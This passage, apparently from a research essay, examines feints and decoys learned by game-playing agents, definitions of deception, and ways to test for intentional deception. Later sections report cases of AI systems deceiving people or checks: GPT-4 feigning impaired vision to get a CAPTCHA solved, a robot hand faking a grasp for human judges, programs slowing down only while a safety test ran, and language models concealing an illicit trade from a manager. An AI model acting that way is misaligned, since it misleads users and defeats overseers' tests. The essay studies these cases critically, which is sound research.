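It also has to get the length right. If the feint is too short, the real punch arrives while the opponent is still blocking, and if it is too long, the opponent hits first. Suppose an opponent keeps its guard up for 0.5 seconds after the feint begins and lands a punch of its own at 0.9 seconds. A feint that turns back after c seconds lasts 2c, and the real attack takes another 0.3 seconds to land. The feint works if:

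0.5 < 2c + 0.3 < 0.9

The fist must therefore turn back between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after it starts. These numbers are invented, but Liu and Peng describe the same three outcomes.

A boxer equipped with feints has an ordinary policy and a feint policy. The program considers a feint when the boxer is almost in position for a high-scoring attack that the ordinary policy is unlikely to choose, typically because the opponent would stop it. It then looks ahead by simulating the feint, the attack and a few further steps. If this sequence scores higher than the same number of simulated steps under the ordinary policy, the boxer performs the whole sequence and then returns to the ordinary policy.

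The score for this comparison gives little weight to rewards during the feint and much more to those during the attack. It also includes a bonus for changing the course of the game, measured by how far the players' positions and actions differ from what they would be without the feint policy. Liu and Peng therefore supply both a template for the feint and something close to a reward for it.

Tests of the method used a boxing game on a flat plane, with 22 movements from Mixamo, an animation library, split into more than 250 small actions. The tests used four learning algorithms designed for several agents at once to train the players: MADDPG, MASAC, MATD3 and MAD3PG. In each test, only one player could use the feint system.

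In the one-on-one game without feints, the two players earned similar rewards under three of the four algorithms, while under MASAC one player had an unstable lead. When that player could feint, it gained a clear advantage under all four. In the three-on-three game, the player with feints earned more than its opponents and its own teammates, who were rewarded separately. Liu and Peng report that feints generally added less than 5% to the running time, since only one of the two policies has to run at each step.

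Liu and Peng report these results as training curves and don't state how many times they repeated the training. A more serious problem is that the feinting player could look ahead and its opponents could not. Suppose a feint sequence and an ordinary sequence earn the same reward on average, and each varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. A player that can accurately predict both rewards and choose the higher one will earn about 5.6 points above that average, even though feints are no better than ordinary play. A fairer control would let the other player look ahead in the same way and choose between two ordinary sequences.

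Liu and Peng also report that feints increased the diversity of play in a six-player game adapted from AlphaStar. Their main evidence is that exploitability, the amount players could gain by switching to their best responses, fell from about 0.097 to 0.049. But low exploitability means that play is hard to beat, not that it is diverse. If a game has one dominant move, players can reach zero exploitability by always making that move.

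### Boxers that learn from recordings

In *Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-Player Competitive Sports* (2021), Won, Gopinath and Hodgins trained simulated boxers and fencers from recordings of human movement. According to Liu and Peng, the recordings included feints. If so, the feints themselves came from people, though training may have taught the characters when to use them.

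Later projects have built on this work. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, for example, adapts its reward terms for a boxing match between two simulated Unitree G1 robots. Strikes to the head or torso reduce the opponent's hit points, and a robot also loses reward when parts of its own body press together.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained G1 robots to box with about 30 minutes of movement data from professional boxers, including mirror-image copies. The data cover strikes, defence, footwork and the transitions between them. One network first learned to reproduce these movements. The researchers then compressed its skills into 32 numbers, so a second network could choose a movement by setting those numbers instead of controlling 29 joints directly. The second network practised against an opponent that stood still, then learned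 by self-play.

The recordings made a large difference. A bout ended when any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground, and robots that learned by directly controlling their joints lost every bout against the full system. Adding a reward for moving like the recorded boxers helped, but they still lost 92.5% of their bouts. A robot that keeps falling over has little chance to discover tactics, which helps explain why designers of humanoid fighters supply human movements.

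Yin and colleagues looked for human-like boxing in snapshots of the simulation, including slips (small movements out of the path of a punch), counters and rhythmic footwork. An earlier version of the paper (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the system produced "slip-and-counter tactics". However, a slip is a dodge, and the later version reports no feints. Even if the robots did feint, the recordings would be an obvious possible source, unless someone had checked that they contained no feints.

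Training with recordings can also discourage feints. In the full system, a fifth of the reward's weight goes to moving like the recorded boxers, so the robot would lose some reward for a half-finished punch unlike anything in the recordings. It would still be rewarded for a feint copied from a boxer.

The robots' observations also limit which feints could work. The network that chooses tactics receives the position of the opponent's fists relative to the robot's torso, and of the robot's fists relative to the opponent's torso. A fist that starts forward and stops might affect it, but a dropped shoulder that would deceive a human boxer probably wouldn't, because the network doesn't directly observe the opponent's shoulders or hips.

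The landing rate, one of the paper's main measures, could make a good feinter look worse. It is the share of attacks that make contact with more than 10 newtons of force. Suppose one robot throws 100 real punches and lands 60, while another throws 60 real punches and 40 fakes, and lands 45. The second robot lands 75% of its real punches, but if the measure counts fakes as attacks, its landing rate is 45%, lower than the first robot's 60%. The full system had the highest landing rate in the study, 68.5%, but that figure does not measure how often it feinted.

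### A fencer with only a score to maximise

The strongest evidence for an emergent trick in a simulated physical contest comes from a fencing game. In *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker and a protector, each with seven joints and a sword. The attacker earns a point by placing its sword in a target area between them, but loses ten if its sword touches the protector's there. It gains ten if the protector leaves its sword in the target area for more than two seconds. The protector loses whatever the attacker gains.

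Attacking is therefore risky. If each attack ends in either a clean point or a penalty, attacking raises the attacker's score on average only when the chance of contact is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Any trick that first moves the protector's sword out of the way is very valuable. The rule against waiting also makes tricks easier, because the protector can't just keep its sword on the target. It has to respond to the attacker, so the attacker can influence where the sword goes.

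Yang and colleagues trained 70 pairs of agents, with ten random seeds in each of seven settings. One setting used ordinary MADDPG, in which both agents update at the same time, each treating the other's current policy as fixed. In the other six, one agent was the "leader", whose updates took into account how the opponent would respond to them.

The strike-or-feint game shows what this does. In that game, the attacker strikes with probability p, the defender commits with probability q, and the ordinary gradient for p is 1.2 − 3.2q. If the attacker is the leader, the method of Yang and colleagues adds a second term:

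1.2 − 3.2q + (3.2/λ)(1.2 − 3.2p)

The number λ (lambda) controls how much the leader allows for the defender's response. A larger λ makes the update closer to the ordinary one. Suppose the attacker strikes 90% of the time and the defender commits 37.5% of the time. The ordinary gradient is then zero, so it leaves the attacker's strategy unchanged. With λ at 3.2, the second term is −1.68, which pushes the attacker towards feinting before the defender has learned to commit more often. With small enough steps, the second term also makes the two players spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of circling around it.

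The leader's updates account for how the opponent's policy would change, which requires access to the opponent's parameters. This happens only during training, so the finished attacker doesn't necessarily predict the protector's movements during a bout.

After training, each attacker played 100 games against a protector with hand-written rules. Many attackers had become cautious and seldom attacked. The best two had both been trained with the attacker as leader, and none of the best five had been trained with the protector as leader. According to Yang and colleagues, the best two had learned to trick the protector into an awkward joint position, then attack while it was partly trapped and trying to get out.

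A robot is in an awkward position when it can't easily move its hand in every direction. For a flat arm with two joints, a common measure of this freedom is the product of the lengths of the two parts and the sine of the elbow's bend. The measure is highest when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees and falls to about 17% of that at 10 degrees. A protector in an awkward position may see the real attack at once and still be unable to reach it.

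This case meets all three requirements for calling a trick emergent. The scoring rules are public and contain no term for misleading the protector, the agents had no demonstrations, and the researchers repeated the training with different seeds. The repetitions were not fully independent because all 70 pairs started from the same two pre-trained policies. Those policies had learned the game from its score, but starting from them may have made the trick easier to find.

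The evidence that the trick was a feint is weaker. Yang and colleagues describe it only briefly and don't report how often it occurred or how many points it earned. The hand-written protector always moved its sword between the target and the nearest part of the attacker's sword, with some randomness. An attacker could therefore steer it without pretending to attack, by moving its own sword to a place that was awkward to cover. As with MaNa's raids on AlphaStar's base, responding would then put the opponent at a disadvantage even if the attacker disguised nothing.

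### Does feinting need a template?

Liu and Peng argue that existing learning methods can't model feints effectively because a feint requires "intricate planning". Their experiments don't test this, since they didn't count feints by the ordinary players. The players' rewards don't show whether they feinted, because two players would end up with similar rewards if they feinted equally well or if neither ever feinted.

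The fencing result counts against the strongest version of Liu and Peng's claim. Two attackers learned to set up an opponent without a template, using a modified form of MADDPG, one of the four algorithms they used. The first-wave bait in Dota 2 also developed without a template. OpenAI's wrestler and penalty kicker may be further examples, but their tricks are less well documented.

The weaker claim that templates make feints easier to discover is more plausible. Suppose a fake punch requires five backward steps in a row, and an untrained policy independently chooses a backward step 5% of the time. It will complete the withdrawal in only about three of every ten million attempts. A template turns the same movement into a single choice that the agent can try repeatedly. Without a template, the agent may need a long series of partly successful movements to learn the full withdrawal.

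The fencing study can't show whether ordinary MADDPG is worse at finding tricks than the modified version. Yang and colleagues describe the trick in two of the 30 attackers trained as leaders and in none of the ten ordinary attackers. But if every attacker had a 2 in 30 chance of learning the trick, ten runs would fail to produce it about half the time. Other attackers may also have learned it but scored too low to be noticed.

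Templates can produce only the kinds of feint that a designer has thought of. Half a punch is an obvious feint, but a template based on human boxing would probably leave out much less obvious ones, such as luring a robot into a position where its elbow is nearly straight.

### A decoy attack by a team

Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, describe a trick that required several agents. In their game, FortAttack, five attackers try to reach a fort defended by five guards, and every agent can shoot a short laser beam. The attackers win if any one of them reaches the fort. The guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out.

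Deka and Sycara trained both teams with PPO. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort. The attackers then began approaching from several directions so that one could slip past at the side, and the guards spread out in response. In the next stage, which Deka and Sycara call "Deceive", most of the attackers advanced on the right while one held back on the left. The guards shot at the group on the right, and the remaining attacker reached the fort. The guards later learned to cover a wider area.

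The advance on the right works as a decoy, but it is also a real threat, like a good feint in fencing. If the guards ignored it, several attackers would enter the fort.

It is less clear that any attacker acted as a decoy for the sake of its team. In the published list of rewards, the large reward for reaching the fort goes only to the attacker that gets there, and an attacker that the guards shoot loses reward even if a teammate then wins. The attackers share one network, but that alone doesn't credit one attacker's actions with another's reward. A simpler explanation is that the attackers on the right were trying to reach the fort themselves, while the one on the left had learned that it did better by waiting. The team's attack would then mislead the guards even though each attacker was pursuing its own reward.

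The study offers unusual evidence that the guards responded to the decoy. Each guard's network assigns a weight to every attacker, and the weights always add up to 100%, so a guard that gives more attention to one attacker gives less to the others. With five attackers and equal scores, each gets 20%. If one attacker's score rises by 2, its weight increases to about 65% and the other four fall to about 9% each.

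In one recorded sequence, a guard at first gave roughly equal weight to all the attackers, then more to one advancing aggressively from the right. Its weight on the attacker to the left increased only when that attacker was already close to the fort. This fits a diversion, but a network can give an attacker little weight and still respond to it. A better test would replay the position without the group on the right and check whether the guard shot the attacker on the left sooner.

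FortAttack also rewarded agents for more than winning. Attackers received a small reward for moving towards the fort and a small penalty for moving away, and both teams received a penalty for missed shots. Deka and Sycara made this last penalty larger for attackers because otherwise the attackers always won. They also argued that real attackers would want to sneak in without revealing themselves by shooting. None of these terms rewards using a decoy, so the tactic can still count as emergent, but the designers did encourage stealth.

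Deka and Sycara don't report repeating the training that produced this sequence of tactics, so it is unknown how often a decoy attack appears. They also trained one guard policy against attackers drawn at random from all the earlier stages, and the guards' reward then rose steadily instead of swinging. This suggests that guards can prepare for the decoy and the older tactics together, though the combined reward doesn't show how well they handled each one.

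### Movements that only confuse

An opponent can also make an agent fail without faking any particular action. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained new opponents against fixed copies of agents that OpenAI had released from its simulated contests, including the wrestlers and penalty kickers. The new opponents learned to beat these agents through strange movements, with less than 3% of the training time their victims had received. In the penalty game, for example, the new goalkeeper didn't stand up properly, yet the kicker often failed to score.

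A feint exploits a learned response that is usually correct, such as blocking when a fist comes forward. A goalkeeper twitching on the ground, however, doesn't resemble the start of a save, and it probably beats the kicker because the kicker's network responds badly to movements that were absent from its training.

A feint and a meaningless movement that disrupts the victim's network can look alike in an experiment. Gleave and colleagues found that victims did better when they couldn't see these strange opponents. This shows that the movement works through what the victim observes, but not that it suggests a false action, because hiding a feint would help a defender too. A predictor trained on ordinary play could help separate the two. It should confidently predict the wrong action before a feint is revealed, but might spread its predictions across many actions when it sees meaningless twitching,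 although networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Testing the movement on a different kind of opponent would provide a second check, since a person or a simple script has no reason to fall over when a goalkeeper twitches.

In the fencing game, the attackers' high scores are unlikely to have come from merely confusing the protector, which was hand-written and used a geometric rule to decide where to put its sword. Unfamiliar movements could not disturb it the way they disturb a neural network, so the attackers had to beat the rule.

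Defences against the two kinds of attack also differ. In the strike-or-feint game, even a perfect defender sometimes falls for a feint, because a defender that always waited would be hit by every real strike. A kicker, however, could learn to ignore a goalkeeper's meaningless twitches without getting any worse against a normal goalkeeper. In practice, such robustness has been hard to achieve. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against one of their strange opponents, it learned to cope with that opponent, but they could then train a new opponent that beat it.

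## Whether a feinting agent deceives

Biologists, AI researchers and philosophers have defined deception differently, and a learned feint meets some of their definitions more easily than others. A fake punch that makes a boxer block the wrong side may count as deception, depending on the definition, but a goalkeeper's meaningless twitch that makes a kicker miss hardly does.

### Three definitions

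Biologists define deception without mentioning beliefs because the definition has to cover insects. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes of females of another species and eat the males that respond, but nobody supposes that they intend to deceive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* gives three criteria for this "functional deception". The signal belongs to the animal's normal repertoire, the animal gives it out of context, so the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's typical response benefits the sender. A half-finished punch fits these criteria quite well. Punches are part of the boxer's repertoire, this one comes when no hit will follow, and the opponent's block gives the boxer an opening.

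*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) gives a stricter definition, which requires a deceptive state to have "the (etiological) function of causing a misinformative state" and actually to cause one. An etiological function is the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured them. This definition separates deception from error. A monkey that gives a false alarm because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator is not deceiving, since alarm calls exist because they are right often enough to be useful.

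Artiga and Paternotte also argue that deception doesn't require a signal. One of their examples is a fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach. This is a bait, and a learned bait could count as deception in the same way.

In the 2024 journal version of their survey, Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve "some outcome other than the truth". This definition requires the victim, but not the AI system, to have beliefs. Park and colleagues consider it enough that the system's behaviour regularly tends to produce false beliefs and that this serves some other outcome, such as winning.

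The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional philosophical definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require speech. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A fencer's feint can qualify on the same grounds, but a program's feint qualifies only if the program has beliefs and intentions.

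| Definition | What the opponent must have | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Functional deception | A misinformative state | A history in which misleading others explains the behaviour |
| Systematic production of false beliefs | A false belief | A regular pattern of behaviour that serves an outcome other than truth |
| Intentional deception | A false belief | An intention to cause that belief, and the belief that it is false |

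### The argument from selection

The functional definition offers the easiest route to the conclusion that a learned feint is deception. The argument has three premises:

1. The movement misleads the opponent.
2. Training produced the movement because it misleads opponents.
3. A movement that exists because it misleads is deceptive, whatever goes on inside the agent.

One objection to the claim that the movement misleads is that the opponent may have no beliefs. Its network may turn an approaching fist into a raised arm much as a tap below the kneecap produces a kick, and nobody can deceive a knee. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies Park and colleagues' definition to bouts between two programs. The functional definition asks only for a misinformative state, and Artiga and Paternotte allow several accounts of what that is. One comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures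 the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

A message carries misinformation if it makes something false more probable or something true less probable. Suppose the attacker in the strike-or-feint game makes its opening movement 40% of the time, and 37.5% of those movements become strikes. The movement raises the probability of a strike from 15% to 37.5%, an increase of log₂(2.5), or about 1.32 bits. If the movement turns out to be a feint, it has made a strike more probable when none was coming, so it carried misinformation. Yet a defender who sees the movement and estimates the chance of a strike at 37.5% is right. The movement can therefore misinform this defender without giving it a belief that is false in any ordinary sense. This means a feint at equilibrium may be deception under the functional definition but not under the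 definition used by Park and colleagues.

However, this measure applies very broadly. The same opening movement raises the probability of a feint from 25% to 62.5%, which is also 1.32 bits, so it carries misinformation even when a real strike follows. Artiga and Paternotte mention critics who find Skyrms's account of deception too liberal for similar reasons. In their own account, the function requirement has to distinguish the feint from the strike.

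An opponent's network can be misinformed in a fairly plain sense. If its internal activity during a feint closely matches its activity before a real strike, and that activity produces the block, the network is responding as if a strike were coming. But the hand-written protector in Yang and colleagues' fencing game followed the real position of the attacker's sword, so an attacker could trap it without misinforming it.

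The agent was rewarded only for winning, which is another objection to the claim about training, but such a reward can still give a feint the function of misleading. Natural selection likewise favours fireflies that leave more offspring, and the false flash has the function of luring males because that is how it helped fireflies reproduce. In the strike-or-feint game, a feint averages +0.88 against a defender who commits 90% of the time. Exchanges in which the defender commits contribute +0.90 to that average and the rest contribute −0.02, so all of the pressure to feint comes from the defender's wrong responses.

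This reply works only if the movement earned reward during training by misleading the opponent. OpenAI's penalty kicker may have learned its quick sideways steps because they lined it up with the ball. If the steps later happened to fool defenders, that would be a by-product, unless further training then preserved them because they fooled defenders. Replays with the finished agent show only what a movement does now. To find out why the movement became common, an experimenter would have to repeat the replays with policies saved throughout training, hiding the movement from the opponent each time, and check whether misleading the opponent was already helping the agent win while the movement was becoming common.

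One objection is that such a history is enough for deception only if the meaning of the word is changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls weakening the definition of deception a "tempting move" for people who study AI, because it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. The encyclopedia notes that many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent.

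Artiga and Paternotte reply that a definition requiring intention would exclude the firefly, which counts as a deceiver in both biology and common sense, and would be hard to apply to monkeys, whose intentions are uncertain. This is a good reason to keep a functional sense of the word, but not to expect a functional deceiver to behave like an intentional one. An agent that wants its opponent to believe something false can look for a new way to produce that belief when the old one fails, whereas an agent with only a reinforced habit may just repeat the habit.

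Another objection is that the rules permit feints and players expect them. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case from the philosopher Carson, in which two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits and each knows the other does so. On Carson's definition they aren't lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what he says. But a feint isn't a statement, and people who expect to be misled can still be misled. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. The deception depends on Trofim's suspicion. Permission matters morally, since a boxer who feints betrays no trust, but it doesn't change whether the feint misleads.

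The argument therefore holds for any movement that misinforms the opponent and that the agent learned because it does so. The main gap in the reported cases is evidence for the second premise, that the agent learned the movement for this reason. The first-wave bait in Dota 2 is a good candidate, but OpenAI didn't publish the comparisons that would show why the bot learned it.

### What intention would add

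An agent can intend to mislead only if it represents, in some form, what its opponent expects. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes "model-free" deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, from "model-based" deception, which targets the other player's inferences. OpenAI's researchers didn't know which description better fitted their sumo wrestler.

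Some programs clearly belong in the model-based group because their designers built in a model of the other player, so there is no need to infer one from the play. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, one artificial agent makes offers to another. The receiver tries to infer whether the sender is choosing at random or pursuing its own interests, and it expects a self-interested sender to begin by offering nothing. The sender runs a copy of this reasoning and finds that almost any opening offer above zero will make it look random. It therefore imitates a random sender, and the receiver stops rejecting its offers strategically.

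Philosophers disagree about how much must be found inside a learned policy for it to count as having beliefs and desires. In an appendix to their preprint, Park and colleagues describe a view on which a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its actions well enough. Others also require internal representations with the right content and effects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses the "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

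In the invented example of the charge, the rule "step aside when the charger is between 0.6 and 0.9 metres away" predicts the simulated wrestler's sidestep just as well as any explanation based on beliefs. Attributing beliefs to the wrestler is justified only if it predicts something that the rule doesn't.

### Evidence from inside a puzzle-solving agent

The nearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle with no opponent in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a Sokoban-playing agent planned ahead. The agent had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, with no built-in model of how the game works.

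The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each of the 64 squares, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Both did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed a good deal about its future moves. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

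A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they added numbers to the agent's internal activity that the probe decodes as "never step here" on the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90–99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered. Random alterations of similar size had the same effect in 28–34% of trials. When they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, they succeeded in 56–81% of trials, against 4–32% with random alterations.

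This is strong evidence that training for reward can produce planning, so learning by trial and error doesn't rule out foresight in a feinting agent. But the Sokoban agent's network was laid out like the board and ran three rounds of computation for every move. These features may have made planning easier for the agent to learn or for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues report further evidence from a small version of *Pac-Man* and from another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

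To feint intentionally, an agent must plan its own actions and also represent what someone else thinks it will do. The probes in Sokoban decoded only what the agent would do.

### How to test a feinting agent

An experimenter could first test whether the agent plans its feints in advance. Suppose a strike and a feint look identical for the first 0.1 seconds, and the attacker feints in 62.5% of exchanges. Always guessing a feint would then be right 62.5% of the time. If a probe of the attacker's network predicts the move with 95% accuracy during those 0.1 seconds, the attacker has already chosen between them. If no probe beats 62.5%, the attacker may be choosing only when the movements diverge.

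In that case there would be no plan to feint when the movement began. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrates the same point with language models. He told them to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was in the same state at that moment, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked what they had chosen, the answers were spread over the ten options, so each choice was made only when he asked about it.

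Decoding the opponent's expectation is harder, because a defender who expects an attack on the left will usually shift to the left. A probe that seems to detect the expectation may only be detecting the defender's position. To separate the two, the experimenter would need pairs of opponents in the same position with different expectations. For example, one defender might have fallen for two feints earlier in the bout, while the other has seen only real strikes.

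If the probe can tell these cases apart, the next step is to alter the activity it reads, as Bush and colleagues did. An attacker that feints because it expects the defender to fall for it should feint less when the altered activity represents the defender as wary. But there is a simpler explanation for such a drop, which is that the activity might only represent recent failed feints. To separate the two, the experimenter could make the attacker slip after a feint that fooled the defender. An attacker that tracks only its own results should then feint less, while one that tracks the defender's expectation would have no such reason to.

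Another test is to pit the agent against opponents it cannot fool, without letting it learn from them. Shkolnikov did something like this with two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger and had to report to a manager, Amy. In some versions Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what the report would tell her. Before each model answered, he measured how strongly it favoured concealing the tip. With the payoff held neutral, Amy's ignorance raised this preference by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen.

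Whether the report could mislead Amy therefore made a difference, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the wording of the question. With positively framed questions, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

The equivalent for a feinting agent would be to block the opponent's view. But an agent that has often faced blinded opponents may have learned from the rewards alone that feints don't work on them, so the obstacle would have to be new. For example, the agent could learn in one task that a screen blocks its own view, and then meet an opponent standing behind the same kind of screen. If it stopped feinting before any feint had failed, a reinforced habit would be a poor explanation.

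Researchers have studied parts of this problem separately. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues gave agents a component for representing an opponent's intent. Earlier methods had fixed in advance what to represent, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. The researchers found that the most useful choice varied from task to task, so they let the agent learn a mixture. This helps an agent predict what its opponent will do, which is different from knowing what the opponent expects. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer, with a method for influencing opponents that works directly on their beliefs, but its designers also supplied the representation.

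*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looked for a representation that nobody had designed. Using 4000 trials of simple repeated games, it trained linear probes to read an opponent's strategy from the internal activity of language models. The same approach could be tried on an AI wrestler or boxer. No one seems to have published such a test on an agent that feints, although OpenAI's wrestlers and kickers have been publicly available since 2017. For now, there is no direct evidence either way on whether any agent with a learned feint represents what its opponent expects.

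### From games to AI in general

Park and colleagues list AlphaStar's supposed feint alongside poker bluffs, Cicero's broken promises in Diplomacy, and GPT-4's claim to have impaired vision, which it made to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. They conclude that a range of AI systems have learned to deceive people. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), makes the stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when outside conditions trigger them.

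Part of this inference is sound. Feints show that rewarding an outcome can produce misleading behaviour that nobody asked for, and the same process can occur outside games. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The judges watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The task had no opponent, and the system had no explicit awareness of the judges.

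Misleading behaviour can be dangerous even when it is unintentional, because it can make a safety test fail even if the system being tested has no concept of a test. In an experiment with evolving programs, also described in Park and colleagues' survey, researchers ran a test that was supposed to eliminate variants that copied themselves too fast. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly whenever the test was running.

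Even within games, the fact that agents can learn to feint does not mean that they will. When Wampler and colleagues let their tag players change direction more often, the feints disappeared, although the players' goals were as opposed as before. Incentives depend on such details. A wrestler's gain is its opponent's loss, whereas a chatbot and its user often share a goal, and developers train the chatbot largely on human writing. The frequency of feints in a wrestling simulator is therefore almost no evidence of how often a chatbot lies.

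Critics have also questioned the evidence about language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that many claims rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, though it doesn't claim that scheming is unlikely. The claim about AlphaStar's feint is similarly weak because it rests on one news article.

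Shkolnikov objects to Park and colleagues' definition. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it, as a deceiver would, but it doesn't choose false reports for their effect. Park and colleagues could answer that the system isn't pursuing any outcome, so its reports don't meet their definition. The objection is stronger against their survey's inclusion of language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model can do this just because the mistake is common in its training text. Shkolnikov accepts that the definition is useful for classifying risks but calls it "too coarse for mechanistic attribution".

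By his standard, game-playing agents provide some of the clearer cases. He uses poker as a baseline because misrepresenting a hand can raise a player's expected winnings. Agents that learn entirely by self-play also avoid a problem he finds in language models, whose deceptive strategies may come from the prompt or the training text. In his trading experiment, giving a model a goal and a reason to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling it how to conceal the tip, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Dota 2's first-wave bait can't have come from a prompt or from human games, because the bot had neither. But the bait is evidence about the bot's training, and claims about language models need evidence from tests of language models, such as the one with Amy.

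Shkolnikov's study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only two models. Park and colleagues might also reply that society can't wait for philosophers to settle what an AI system believes. To prevent harm, they consider it enough to ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. That test is reasonable for deciding which systems to watch but doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. Park and colleagues recommend research on "AI lie detectors", which would compare a system's outputs with what it internally represents as true. Such a detector might catch a model whose output denies a tip that it represents internally. It would probably find nothing in a wrestler whose network maps the sight of a charging opponent directly to a sidestep. To detect that kind of deception, an experimenter has to test the opponent's response, by hiding the wrestler's movement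 from the opponent and checking whether the wrestler still wins as often.

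## How human feints differ from learned ones

Sports psychologists have measured how much a misleading movement changes an opponent's response by showing people the same action with and without the misleading part and comparing their reactions. Nobody has reported measuring this in OpenAI's wrestlers. *How to Trick Your Opponent* (Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt, 2017) reviews 24 studies of fakes and disguised actions, with 1166 participants in all. In 17 of the 21 studies that compared deceptive actions directly with honest ones, deception made people worse at anticipating what the other player would do.

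### Reading an opponent's body

A football goalkeeper who waits to see where a penalty is going may not reach it in time. *Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise* explains that the goalkeeper may therefore have to dive before the kicker's movements reveal the direction.

Researchers often test what people can tell from early movements by stopping a video partway through an action and asking viewers what will happen next. Jackson and colleagues did this with rugby players running towards the camera, some of whom made a deceptive sidestep. Fourteen experts judged the runner's final direction equally well with and without the deception, while 14 novices did worse with it. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) describes a replication in which the sidestep misled skilled players too, though less than novices.

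Experts seem to judge a runner's direction from different parts of the body than novices do. A runner can turn the shoulders or plant a foot out to one side without going that way, but can't change direction without moving the body's centre of mass. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, tested rugby players in virtual reality and found that experts relied on the centre of mass, while novices relied on the upper trunk and the outstretched foot. Similarly, in an eye-tracking study in the 2017 review, experts looked mostly at the runner's hips and lower trunk, and novices at the chest.

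According to *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves*, highly skilled players also often react later than novices when an opponent may be faking, and are more accurate as a result. Waiting is easier for players who can make up the lost time. In a test with seven football goalkeepers, those who could move across the goal faster started their dives later.

Experience can also make people easier to fool. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes an experiment in which boxers watched videos of an opponent and used a joystick to dodge attacks and exploit openings. They had to keep the joystick still for feints, whereas in most other experiments viewers choose between left and right. Experts responded to 47% of the feints, intermediate boxers to 30% and beginners to 23%. Experienced boxers may have learned to respond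 to anything that looks like a punch, because ignoring a real one is more harmful than dodging a fake. Handball goalkeepers have the opposite bias and judge too many throws to be fakes.

### The head fake

The most closely studied human feint is the head fake in basketball, in which a player looks one way and passes the other. In *Early postural dynamics reveal the rapid processing of fake social cues* (2026), Güldenpenning, Schulze Frielinghaus and colleagues showed videos of such passes to 20 sports students with no particular basketball experience. The students stood on a force plate, which measures shifts in weight, and had to hit a button on the side of the pass, as if to intercept the ball.

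The students lifted their hands 388 milliseconds (ms) after the video began when there was no head fake, and after 434 ms when there was one. Their movement to the button also took longer after a head fake, so they reached it at 775 ms instead of 706 ms. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second covers about 70 centimetres in those extra 69 ms.

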